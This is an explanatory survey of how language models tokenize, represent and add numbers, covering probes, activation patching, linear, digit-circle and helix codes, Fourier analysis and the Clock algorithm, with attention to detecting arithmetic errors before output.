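# How language models represent and compute with numbers, and whether their arithmetic errors can be detected before output

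## How a language model reads, computes and writes a number

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. It has no separate unit for arithmetic, so it completes "147 + 255 =" with the same network it uses to complete a sentence. It usually produces 402, but occasionally it produces a wrong number that looks just as plausible. A wrong digit may be harmless in casual use but can do serious harm in a drug dose, a payment or a tax bill.

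Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations of neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys its methods, and most of the terms used below are common to the field. Most findings about arithmetic come from small models with published weights, because anyone can run these and record what happens inside. The models that recur are Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, the 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, and the older GPT-J.

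### From text to tokens

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, the units the model works with. A number may be one token or several. Llama 3's vocabulary has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999 (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, *Convergent Evolution*, 2026), so Llama 3 reads 147 + 255 = as four tokens (147, +, 255, =) and writes the answer, 402, as one. Gemma and Mistral split numbers into single digits, so they read the same sum, an example used in *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025), as eight tokens and write the answer as three. Qwen also splits numbers into digits, according to the overview in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026).

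Longer numbers bring in another choice, the direction of grouping:

| Model | 147 | 8302080 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Qwen, Mistral | 1 · 4 · 7 | 8 · 3 · 0 · 2 · 0 · 8 · 0 |
| Llama 3.1, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 147 | 830 · 208 · 0 |
| Trinity Large | 147 | 8 · 302 · 080 |

Early tokenizers split numbers inconsistently. OpenAI's GPT-3 used a vocabulary of character strings that were frequent on the internet, so 710 might have its own token while 711 did not. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, trace how later models moved to single digits or groups of three, and test how the direction of grouping affects addition. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, with and without commas, which force the tokenizer to group digits from the right. With commas, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9. Replacing the comma with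 a space, a full stop or a hash sign made little difference. Separators that kept the grouping from the left brought no such gain, so simply having more tokens to work with does not explain the improvement.

The likely cause is that the answer's tokens don't line up with the inputs' tokens. When digits are grouped in threes from the left, 8302080 + 3529456 is split into 830·208·0 + 352·945·6, and the answer, 11831536, into 118·315·36. The units digit has its own token in both inputs but shares one with the tens digit in the answer. With this grouping, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 8.25 per cent on problems where the answer was longer than either input.

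Those models date from 2023, and Singh and Strouse already found a narrower gap in larger ones. Some developers have since changed the grouping. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the right, so that each token keeps a fixed place value. Others seem to have kept grouping from the left. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) measured how many tokens Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 use for digit strings of increasing length. The count rises at the first, fourth and seventh digits and so on, which suggests groups of three from the left, although Anthropic's interface returns only token counts, not the boundaries between tokens.

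### Inside one forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the model's layers, and it yields the next token. It starts by turning every token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer reads from it and adds to it, so that after layer *l*

h(*l*) = h(*l* − 1) + a(*l*) + m(*l*),

where a(*l*) is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and m(*l*) that of its MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron. Since the layers only ever add, researchers can take a finished vector apart and ask which component supplied which piece. The numerical values that arise along the way are the model's activations.

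An attention head copies information from one token position to another. It assigns a weight to each position up to and including the current one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current position's residual stream. An MLP works on a single position. It expands the vector there into a larger set of units called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each and projects the result back into the residual stream.

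In the running example, the prompt takes up four positions in Llama 3, and the next token depends on the vector at the last one, the equals sign. That vector initially encodes only the equals sign, so attention heads have to bring in information about 147 and 255. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) reports heads that attend almost exclusively to operands and operators, wherever they appear in the prompt. MLPs then combine this information. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the equals sign into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, including "402", "302" and "the". A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software either picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to these probabilities.

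The answer to a sum appears in the model's later layers. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, applied that final conversion to the unfinished vector after each layer of GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters. The correct result began to appear only around layers 35 to 40 of 44 for their larger sums, but as early as layer 26 for sums below 100.

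### The leading digit comes first

Addition as taught in school runs from right to left. In 147 + 255, the units give 7 + 5 = 12, so you write 2 and carry 1. The tens give 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so you write 0 and carry 1, and the hundreds give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. A language model writes the answer from left to right. Gemma has to produce the 4 in one forward pass, then appends it to the input, runs again for the 0, and runs a third time for the 2.

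When a model writes the answer to 147 + 255 = 402 one digit at a time, it writes the 4 before the tens and units digits. But the 4 depends on the lower digits of the inputs. If 255 were 252, the sum would be 399, so changing only a units digit in the input changes the first digit of the answer. To get the first digit right, the forward pass that produces it must already account for the carry from the units column, and this is a known source of mistakes. Llama 3 produces all three digits of 402 at once because they form one token, but the same difficulty arises between tokens when an answer exceeds 999.

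### Three ways of producing a figure

Everything so far describes direct answers, which the model gives without intermediate working. It then has only one pass through a fixed number of layers to compute each token. Small models sometimes get even easy problems wrong this way. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. GPT-J answered 80.5 per cent correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 98.0 per cent correctly.

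A model can instead write out intermediate steps before the final answer, a practice called chain of thought. Each step becomes input for the next, so the model can write a carry as a digit rather than keep it implicit in the activations. When Singh and Strouse had GPT-3.5 repeat a plain sum with separators before answering, it was almost as accurate as on sums that already had them. The model still computes each step through ordinary forward passes, however, and can make an error at any of them. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 solve word problems with every step in the form <a+b=c>, and at each equals sign the model had the same task as in a bare sum.

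The last method is to have other software do the arithmetic. The model writes an expression for a calculator, or a line of code, and the software evaluates it and returns the result as text. *IGC* (2025) is an intermediate case, because it attaches a calculator module to Llama 3.1 8B itself. An external calculator will add two whole numbers correctly, but the model may send it the wrong numbers. If an invoice lists 225 and the model sends 147 + 255 instead of 147 + 225, the calculator returns 402 instead of 372. This is a set-up error, a correct computation of the wrong expression. A calculation error is a wrong result for the expression the model set out to compute, such as 302 for 147 + 255.

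### Instruments for looking inside

Researchers who want to know what happens between the input and the answer rely on a handful of methods.

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a quantity from a model's activations. In the simplest case, it multiplies the activation vector by learned weights and adds a constant. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, fed 2,000 numbers to Llama 3 8B, recorded the residual stream, and fitted one probe per digit on 1,800 of them, keeping the other 200 for validation. The probes recovered all digits of a number 91 per cent of the time, averaged over layers from the third onwards. A probe of the same type trained to read the whole value at once succeeded in less than 1 per cent of cases. The contrast suggests that the model stores numbers digit by digit, and it shows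 that a probe's results depend on what it is built to look for.

Activation patching tests whether information in a model's internal vectors affects its output. For example, a researcher runs the prompt 147 + 255 = and saves the vector at the token 147, then runs 347 + 255 =, whose answer is 602, and replaces the vector at 347 with the saved one. If the score for 402, the first prompt's answer, goes up, the saved vector contains information about 147 that the rest of the network uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured how much patching changed the score of the first prompt's answer, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. Researchers can locate the relevant information by replacing vectors one layer or one component at a time.

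In steering, the experimenter changes activations in a chosen direction and observes the output. This usually means adding a vector *v*, scaled by a strength α, to the residual stream *h*, giving *h* + α*v*. Levy and Geva used a related method on Llama 3 8B. Given "375 + 0 =", they flipped the part of the activations that their probe associated with the tens digit, which should shift that digit by five and make the model answer 325. Across the numbers from 0 to 999, such edits produced exactly the intended number 10 per cent of the time for the tens digit and 15 per cent for the hundreds and the units. Roughly half the results came close. A random number would match the intended one 0.1 per cent of the time, so the edited directions do affect the model's answer, but they are evidently not the only influence on it.

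Together, such results can isolate a circuit, the small set of components that causes a given behaviour. For addition in GPT-J, patching 20 of the 448 attention heads reproduced 83.9 per cent of the effect of patching all of them. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes the arithmetic circuit of Llama 3 8B, which uses the same three heads for all four basic operations. Each head attends from the last position to a single earlier token and copies that token's information to the last position. MLPs in the middle and late layers carry out the rest of the computation.

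### Readable information and used information

A successful probe shows that a quantity is decodable, meaning that it can be read from the activations with the right weights, but not that the model uses it. The residual stream accumulates the outputs of successive layers, so it can hold information that later layers never use. The probe may also be detecting something that is only correlated with the quantity. A flexible probe may even compute the quantity itself. For example, given a vector that encodes the final digits 7 and 5, it could learn to report that the sum is even, whether or not the model computed this.

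Barez and colleagues describe partial safeguards. One is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels means little. Another, amnesic probing, deletes the direction that the probe reads and checks whether the model's output changes. A change is evidence that the model uses the information in that direction, but the lack of a change doesn't rule this out, because the network may contain a second copy of the information elsewhere.

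The features a probe relies on can differ from those that affect the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for the truth of factual statements in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They split the model's activations into thousands of component features, then ranked these by how strongly the probe relied on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Deleting features from this shared group flipped the model's answer in 13 to 27 per cent of cases, depending on how many were deleted, against 6 per cent for features that only the probe favoured and 1 per cent for random ones. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap shrank to 12.2 against 8.5 per cent. The results still support a distinction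 between what the probe uses and what the model uses, but a weaker one than the first figures suggest, and only for truth judgements in one model.

Sun and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 2B at the equals sign of three-digit sums. The probes could read the first digit of the correct answer with over 90 per cent accuracy, even though the model got half of the sums wrong. Either the model had the right digit in some form and failed to write it, or the probe was adding the operands itself. To find out which, they checked an early layer. Probes could read the individual digits of the operands there with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy, but they could read the correct sum only in deep layers. If the probe could add the operands itself, it should have been able to produce the sum from the early layer too. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the deep layers hold partial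 and noisy information about the result, which the probe refines. However, the deeper layers might instead hold the operands in a form that is easier for a probe to add, and the test does not rule this out.

This doubt matters less when a probe serves as an alarm than when it serves as an explanation. Barez and colleagues make a similar allowance for probes that flag dangerous behaviour, which only need the signal to be present. But a probe that relies on a signal that merely happens to accompany errors will miss errors that occur without it, and changing a signal that the model does not use will not correct the answer.

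Anyone who relies on the figure may ask whether a calculation error can be detected inside the model before it writes the wrong digits, and if so, whether reading the activations is better or worse than recomputing the figure outside the model. Reading the activations requires access to them and a probe that works on new problems. Recomputing requires an explicit expression and a tool to evaluate it, and a pocket calculator is enough for 147 + 255.

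## What it means for a model to represent a quantity

Designers choose how a pocket calculator stores numbers, but a language model's format comes from training, which adjusts the model's vectors until they help predict text. Researchers then have to find out how those vectors represent a quantity. They have proposed three main codes: a line on which larger numbers lie further along, a separate circle for each decimal digit, and a helix that combines a line with several circles. A probe used to catch errors can miss a number that the model represents exactly if the probe is built for the wrong code.

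### A line for the value

If a model represented numbers along a line, a number's size would correspond to its position along one direction in the residual stream. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) looked for such a direction in Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2. They gave the models addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict a number's base-2 logarithm. They used logarithms because the raw values ranged too widely for a stable fit.

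The probes' predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, yet fewer than half came within 1 per cent of the number. This is possible because the probes predicted each number's logarithm. The logarithms ran from about 3 to 33, so an error of 0.1 hardly affects the correlation, but it can change the number itself by 7 per cent, turning 402 into 431. Zhu and colleagues also tried probes with a hidden layer, which can fit curves, but these did no better.

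The line changes with depth. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the probe gave almost the same prediction for all numbers with the same count of digits. Its estimates were most precise around layer 10 and grew noisier towards the last layers. Other work suggests that the scale is compressed. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that the gaps between successive numbers shrink as the numbers grow. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, revealed this uneven spacing, but a method fitted to predict the value did not. According to *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), the logarithm of a number explains 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in the distances between number vectors, while the count of digits explains only 8 to 15 per cent.

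The linear representation of a number's size is weaker in ordinary text. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested linear probes on Mistral 7B. On a constructed set of decimals and numbers in scientific notation, the probes accounted for over 99.8 per cent of the variation in the numbers' logarithms. On numbers from scientific papers they accounted for 51 per cent, with a median error of 19 per cent of the value. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) found similar figures on web text, with 54 and 55 per cent for two sizes of Gemma 2 and 69 per cent for Qwen3 4B. They also averaged the vectors for each order of magnitude. The averages spread over four or five dimensions, with no clear progression from small to large.

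Models seem to use this rough representation of size. When Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral 7B's activations along the probe's direction in six successive layers, the model's answer increased, by any amount, 73 per cent of the time. When Levy and Geva adapted the method to make Llama 3 8B output a particular number, they succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2025) describes edits to linear subspaces that changed how three models compared numerical attributes of named entities. A rough size is often enough to tell which of two quantities is larger, but not to compute 147 + 255.

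Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously (Student Abstract)*, reconstructed numbers from the vectors of several providers' models. A linear fit accounted for at least 95 per cent of the variation, but the fit was worse when the numbers had more decimal places or included both positive and negative values. Most of the research below concerns whole numbers, while doses and payments often have decimals.

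One of Zhu and colleagues' own experiments suggests that Mistral doesn't represent a number's value along a single line. Mistral reads numbers digit by digit, so they could give it 5678 + 1234 and replace the vector at one digit with the corresponding vector from a run with 9999 in place of 5678. Replacing the vector at the 6 produced 7212, the answer to 5978 + 1234. The vector at that position holds the value of all the digits so far, so the replacement contained 99, but only the second 9 affected the sum.

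### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva's probes look for each decimal digit on a circle of its own. The digit *d* lies at the point

(cos(2π*d*/10), sin(2π*d*/10)),

so that successive digits are 36 degrees apart and 9 is next to 0. They trained the same kind of probe for other number bases, and base 10 stood out. It recovered every digit about nine times in ten in both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, while most other bases stayed below two in ten. Base 5 did better than most but remained well behind.

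For Mistral, this might only reflect the tokenizer, which already splits numbers into digits. Llama 3 receives 147 as one token, which doesn't show that the number ends in 7, so the model must have learned the digits from how people use numbers in text. Without any training on numbers written as words, the Llama 3 probes also identified 69 per cent of the numbers from "zero" to "fifty" at the best layer.

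Levy and Geva's edits to these circles produced the intended number far more often than their edits to the line, but most of the circle edits still failed. The model may therefore encode numbers in other ways alongside the digits.

### The generalized helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a code that contains both a line and circles. They recorded GPT-J's vectors for the numbers 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence down into waves of different periods. The strongest short waves repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, the direction of greatest variation was also close to a straight line. They therefore modelled the vector for a number *a* as

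helix(*a*) = C · B(*a*),

where B(*a*) is a list of nine quantities:

B(*a*) = (*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), cos(2π*a*/5), sin(2π*a*/5), cos(2π*a*/10), sin(2π*a*/10), cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100)).

The first entry is the line. Each sine and cosine pair is a Fourier feature, which places *a* on a circle according to the remainder when *a* is divided by the period. C is a matrix, fitted by regression, that maps the nine quantities into the residual stream. A single circle would give an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring. The generalized helix has four circles that share one line.

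The Fourier transform alone would be weak evidence for this formula. The wave of period 2 shows up with 360 numbers but not with 361, and Kantamneni and Tegmark included the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. Stronger evidence comes from activation patching, where they inserted the helix's approximation of the vector for *a* instead of the real vector and measured how much the correct answer's score rose. If the formula left out something the model needs, the score would rise less than with the real vector.

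They compared the helix with three alternatives of similar size. One was a generic fit, which keeps the nine directions of greatest variation and assumes nothing about numbers. The others were the circles without the line and a polynomial in *a*. The table, calculated from Kantamneni and Tegmark's results for GPT-J, gives the rise in the score as a percentage of the rise from the real vector, each at its best layer. Above 100, the approximation raised the score more than the real vector did:

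| Task | Helix | Circles only | Generic fit | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a odd or even | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| x − a = 0, find x | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix preserves more of the real vector's effect than the generic fit does. Most of this comes from the circles, since removing the line makes little difference. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted a helix to the numbers in scrambled order, and it had no such effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit just any data. Deleting the helix's directions from GPT-J harmed addition about as much as deleting the whole vector.

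The helix does worse than the generic fit on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and the small equation. On multiplication by 1.5, it preserves 66 per cent of the effect, compared with 85 per cent for the generic fit. GPT-J's vectors must therefore contain something useful for these tasks that the helix formula omits.

Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results for the inputs to addition, but the newer Gemma 4 12B did not. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) starts from the directions shown to control a model's numerical answers, then isolates those that match Fourier features. In Llama 3.1 8B, these recovered 84 per cent of the effect of the full set. In Gemma 4 12B, the 11 best-matching directions recovered only 23 per cent, so most of what controls that model's answers lies outside the Fourier features.

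### Why several circles resist noise

The number 17 shows how the circles work together. Its position on each depends on its remainder:

| Period | Remainder of 17 | Angle of 17 | Angle of 18 | One unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | 0° | 180° |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | 216° | 72° |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | 288° | 36° |
| 100 | 17 | 61.2° | 64.8° | 3.6° |

Only the period-100 circle gives every number below 100 its own position, but consecutive numbers on it are 3.6 degrees apart. They are 36 degrees apart on the period-10 circle, but numbers with the same last digit, such as 7, 17 and 27, share a position.

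Suppose noise adds 10 degrees to every angle. On the period-100 circle, 17 moves to 71.2 degrees, which is closest to 20. On the period-10 circle, it moves to 262 degrees, which is still closest to 7. The nearest number to 20 that ends in 7 is 17, so using both circles corrects the error.

Identifying a number from the period-100 circle alone requires an angular error of less than 1.8 degrees. If the last digit is already known to be 7, for example, the remaining candidates (7, 17, 27 and so on) are 36 degrees apart on that circle, so the error only has to be less than 18 degrees. The circles of period 2 and 5 provide a backup for the last digit, because the remainders after division by 2 and by 5 together determine it. The real gain in tolerance is probably less than tenfold, because the same disturbance changes the angle less on a larger circle, and in GPT-J the circles tend to be larger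 for longer periods.

If a number is represented as a position on a line, a small error in the position can change the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for the numbers below 100, and it accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation. But when they added numbers by adding their positions on the line, fewer than 20 per cent of sums below 100 came out right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80 per cent right. Levy and Geva make the same point by comparing a line with separate digits. An error of 1 per cent turns 120 into 121 on a line, but it is too small to turn any one digit into the next.

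The digit circles and the helix are more similar than they look. They are identical for the last digit. For the tens digit, the numbers from 10 to 19 sit at gradually changing positions on the helix's period-100 circle, whereas a pure digit code would put all ten at the same position. Rotating the circle back by 16.2 degrees brings each of them within 16.2 degrees of that position, and a probe that rounds to the nearest digit is correct as long as the error is under 18 degrees. Levy and Geva's probes could therefore read the tens digit correctly from a helix, so their success does not show which code the model uses.

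### Wrong answers that are close in digits

With these codes, mistakes should also follow particular patterns. If noise on the period-100 circle exceeds its tolerance but the last digit stays correct, 17 becomes 7 or 27 rather than 16 or 18. Likewise, a failure on a single digit's circle changes only that digit.

When Levy and Geva had Llama 3 8B add seven numbers at a time in 5,000 problems, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. Across problems with four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. For example, 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a wrong answer is more likely to be 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. GPT-4o, a larger model, made the same kind of errors when adding 15 numbers. In GPT-J, more than 70 per cent of wrong numerical answers to two-number sums were off by exactly 10.

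Comparison errors also suggest that Llama 3 8B doesn't represent numbers as points on a line. Levy and Geva asked the model which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in one digit. Its error rate was 6 per cent when the units differed, 3 per cent for the tens and 8 per cent for the hundreds. If the model placed numbers on a line, it should find 121 and 821 easier to tell apart than 121 and 122.

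The scattered errors are consistent with a digit-based code but do not prove one, because a lost carry in written addition also produces an answer that is off by exactly 10 or 100. Whatever their cause, such errors are hard to catch with a rough estimate. An answer of 412 for 147 + 255, for example, is only 2.5 per cent too high.

### Agreement across models and layers

Different language models seem to encode numbers in similar ways, so researchers may not have to start afresh with each one. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) examined embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the first layer, in Llama 3, Microsoft's Phi 4 and the open OLMo 2 series. These models all have one token for each number up to 999. A probe built from sine and cosine waves identified numbers absent from its training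 set with near-perfect accuracy in almost every model. It was consistently more accurate than probes that assumed a linear, logarithmic or binary encoding.

Kadlčík and colleagues also tested whether the waves matter for arithmetic. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3, their probe misread four numbers (0, 4, 977 and 999). They adjusted the embeddings of these numbers to fit the common pattern and left the rest of the model unchanged. The error rate fell from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent on additions involving these numbers, and from 8.5 to 7.7 per cent on multiplications. The experiment is small, but it shows that an irregular embedding can cause some mistakes.

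The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 is an exception. Its embeddings show little of the wave pattern, and the sinusoidal probe decodes them poorly. Yet the model gets only 0.05 per cent of additions and 0.37 per cent of subtractions wrong, so a model can do accurate arithmetic without regular waves in its embeddings.

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) measured how closely the codes agree across eight models from the same three families. The 63 strongest frequencies in the number embeddings were the same in all eight models. The exact figure means little, because they chose 63 as the largest count that gave complete agreement. However, the embeddings of other word pieces showed no such agreement.

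Štefánik and colleagues then followed numbers through the layers of six models, using sentences from recipes, medical codes, legal documents and mathematical problems. Sinusoidal probes usually read the numbers with over 90 per cent accuracy, and most of the weak results came from the first and last layers. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, a probe trained on one middle layer could also read numbers in most of the other layers. The researchers attribute this mainly to the residual stream, because each layer only adds to it. They have since used such probes to read the results of calculations as well as the inputs.

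Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 all write an answer up to 999 as one token. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out that a model that writes one digit at a time, such as Gemma 2, can compute the later digits in later passes. Such a model therefore has less need to represent the whole answer at once, so findings shared by the other three may not apply to it.

### Numbers longer than one token

The number 12,345,678 takes up several tokens even in Llama 3, so the model has to combine information from them to represent the whole number. Štefánik and colleagues tested how much of a long number they could read from the vector at its last token alone. They used the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and placed numbers of two to six tokens in news articles.

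The sinusoidal probe recovered the immediately preceding piece with 99 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens, and the probe could hardly recover the fifth preceding piece. Attention heads can still fetch the early digits from their own positions. But a monitor that uses only the last token would miss the leading digits of a very long number, which matter most for its size.

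TunedLens, a general-purpose tool, gives a misleading result. For each layer, it learns to translate the unfinished vector into the scores that the model will eventually produce. Applied to the same long numbers, it recovered the preceding pieces only up to two positions back, and with only about 50 per cent accuracy. For ordinary words, it could still recover something five positions back. The sinusoidal probe shows that the digits TunedLens missed were present, so it would be a mistake to conclude from TunedLens that the model keeps track of earlier words better than earlier digits.

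Fu and colleagues obtained a compatible result with numbers up to 999,999. In a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, they could read a number's last three digits from the vector of its last token 92 per cent of the time. Because Llama 3 groups digits from the left, those three digits are often spread over two tokens. For example, 12345 is split into 123 and 45, so the 3 has to come from the first token.

### Waves that do not separate numbers

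Fu and colleagues show that a peak in the Fourier transform does not prove that a model represents a number's last digit. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in word vectors from the 2010s, and in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, which involves no model. People write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than their neighbours, and that alone creates a periodic pattern in the counts.

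To do arithmetic, a model needs to tell numbers apart by their remainders. Fu and colleagues call this separation geometric convergence, and they call the peaks spectral convergence. They test for geometric convergence with a linear probe that predicts *n* mod *T*, the remainder when *n* is divided by *T*.

Their theorem states how the two are related. Let e(*n*) be the vector for each number *n* from 0 to *N* − 1, where *N* is a multiple of *T*. Sort the numbers into *T* groups by remainder, and let μ(*r*) be the average vector of the group with remainder *r* and μ the average of all the vectors. The Fourier power Φ(*T*), the combined strength of all waves that repeat every *T* numbers, then equals

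Φ(*T*) = (*N*/*T*) · Σ ‖μ(*r*) − μ‖², summed over the *T* remainders.

Fourier power therefore measures how far apart the group averages are and ignores how widely each group spreads around its average. The theorem has two parts:

- If Φ(*T*) = 0, no linear probe can predict *n* mod *T* better than chance.
- For any *T* ≥ 2, any *C* > 0 and any ε > 0, there are vectors with Φ(*T*) > *C* for which no linear classifier has an accuracy above 1/*T* + ε.

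Power at a period is never sufficient for separating the remainders, however strong it is. It is necessary only for probes that rely on differences between the group averages, because the proof shows only that these averages coincide without it. Another kind of probe can still do better than chance. Suppose the even numbers lie at −1, −1 and 2 and the odd numbers at 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, yet a cut at zero sorts four of the six numbers correctly.

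The proof of the second part uses vectors with a single component:

e(*n*) = *A* · (*n* mod *T*) + *B* · ⌊*n*/*T*⌋,

where ⌊*n*/*T*⌋ is the number of times *T* goes fully into *n*. For *T* = 10, the number 17 lies at 7*A* + *B*. The Fourier power depends on *A* but not on *B*.

For the numbers 0 to 999, let e(*n*) be *A* times the last digit of *n* plus *B* times the number formed by its other digits. With *A* = 1 and *B* = 0.001, all numbers ending in 7 lie between 7 and 7.1, and nine cuts separate the ten last digits perfectly. With *A* = 1 and *B* = 10, e(*n*) equals *n*. The power at period 10 is the same, but the last digits now cycle from 0 to 9 along the line, and a linear classifier can only divide the line into ten stretches with one label each. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 1/10 + 9/1000, or 10.9 per cent. Multiplying *A* and *B* by the same large factor can raise the power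 to any level without changing the order of the encoded values.

The same thing happens in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained a Transformer and an LSTM, each with a few hundred million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens. The Transformer is the architecture of all the language models named so far in connection with arithmetic. The LSTM is an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the Transformer's embeddings scored 96 for odd and even and 85 for the last digit. The LSTM's embeddings scored about 0 on both, even though their Fourier power at period 10 was greater, because they vary so much within each group that the groups overlap. When Fu and colleagues let each LSTM layer add to its input, as Transformer layers do, the scores rose to 85 and 39.

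The training text also matters. Fu and colleagues replaced every number in it with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies the same. A Transformer trained on this text had the same peaks, but its probe scores fell to chance. When they instead swapped numbers between documents, so that number sequences stayed realistic but no longer matched the surrounding words, the score for the last digit fell from 85 to 29. Number frequencies are therefore enough to produce the peaks, but separation depends largely on the contexts in which numbers appear. Separation also seems to help with arithmetic, since the model trained on the original text later learned to add six- and nine-digit numbers faster than the one trained on random numbers.

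Large models pass the test for the decimal periods. Eight pretrained models, from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, scored close to 100 for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. Seven of them scored at or near chance for remainders after division by 7, which has no simple relation to decimal digits. Only the largest, DeepSeek-V3, did well, with a score of 84.

### Readable, used and stable

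A claim that a model represents numbers in a particular way must meet three criteria: a probe must be able to read the number from the model's activations, the model must use the information the probe reads, and the same encoding must work across contexts.

To show that a number is readable from a model's representations, a probe must work on numbers it was not trained on and fail on a control. When Kadlčík and colleagues shuffled the embeddings among the numbers as a control, their probe's accuracy dropped to zero. A peak in the Fourier transform does not meet this standard, as the LSTM shows. A probe can also fail when the number is present; TunedLens, for example, missed digits that a better-suited probe could read.

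A number can be read accurately from a copy that the model doesn't use. In Llama 2 7B, Zhu and colleagues could read the value of an input number at every later position in the prompt. But when they replaced the vectors at non-number tokens in Mistral 7B, the answer hardly changed, except at the last token, where the result forms. An intervention is also more convincing if it produces a specific number, such as changing 375 into 325, which shows control over a digit. Pushing an answer upwards shows only that a direction has something to do with size.

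Stability is the least tested of the three. The helix describes GPT-J's inputs well for addition and less well for multiplication, and magnitude probes that are nearly perfect on constructed lists lose half their explanatory power on scientific papers. But a code does carry over between tasks in one striking example. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on the phrase "six months after August" and copied part of the resulting activations into an ordinary addition prompt, and the model answered 14. August is the eighth month, so the model had apparently computed 6 + 8 as a step toward answering "February", using the same code that it uses for ordinary addition.

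*The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) reports that numbers keep the same arrangement across tasks, but each task uses its own subspace of the activations. Linear transformations can largely map one subspace onto another. A probe fitted to one task may therefore use the wrong directions for another, even though the model still represents the number in much the same form.

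## How one pass through the model adds two numbers

If a model represents 17 and 38 as positions on circles, it can add them by adding their angles. This procedure is called the Clock algorithm because it works like moving the hand of a clock, where three hours after eleven is two. Neel Nanda and colleagues described it in 2023 in a one-layer network trained only on modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models trained on ordinary text use it too.

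### Adding angles

On the circle of period 10, 17 lies at 252 degrees because it ends in 7, and 38 lies at 288 degrees because it ends in 8. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of the digit 5. The other circles work the same way:

| Period | Angle of 17 | Angle of 38 | Sum of the angles | Remainder of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 1 |
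| 5 | 144° | 216° | 360°, or 0° | 0 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 540°, or 180° | 5 |
| 100 | 61.2° | 136.8° | 198° | 55 |

The period-10 circle doesn't record the carry, because 5 and 15 share a position on it. They have different positions on the period-100 circle, so adding on that circle gives 55 without a separate carrying step. The model only needs to read this circle roughly, because the other three circles show that the answer ends in 5.

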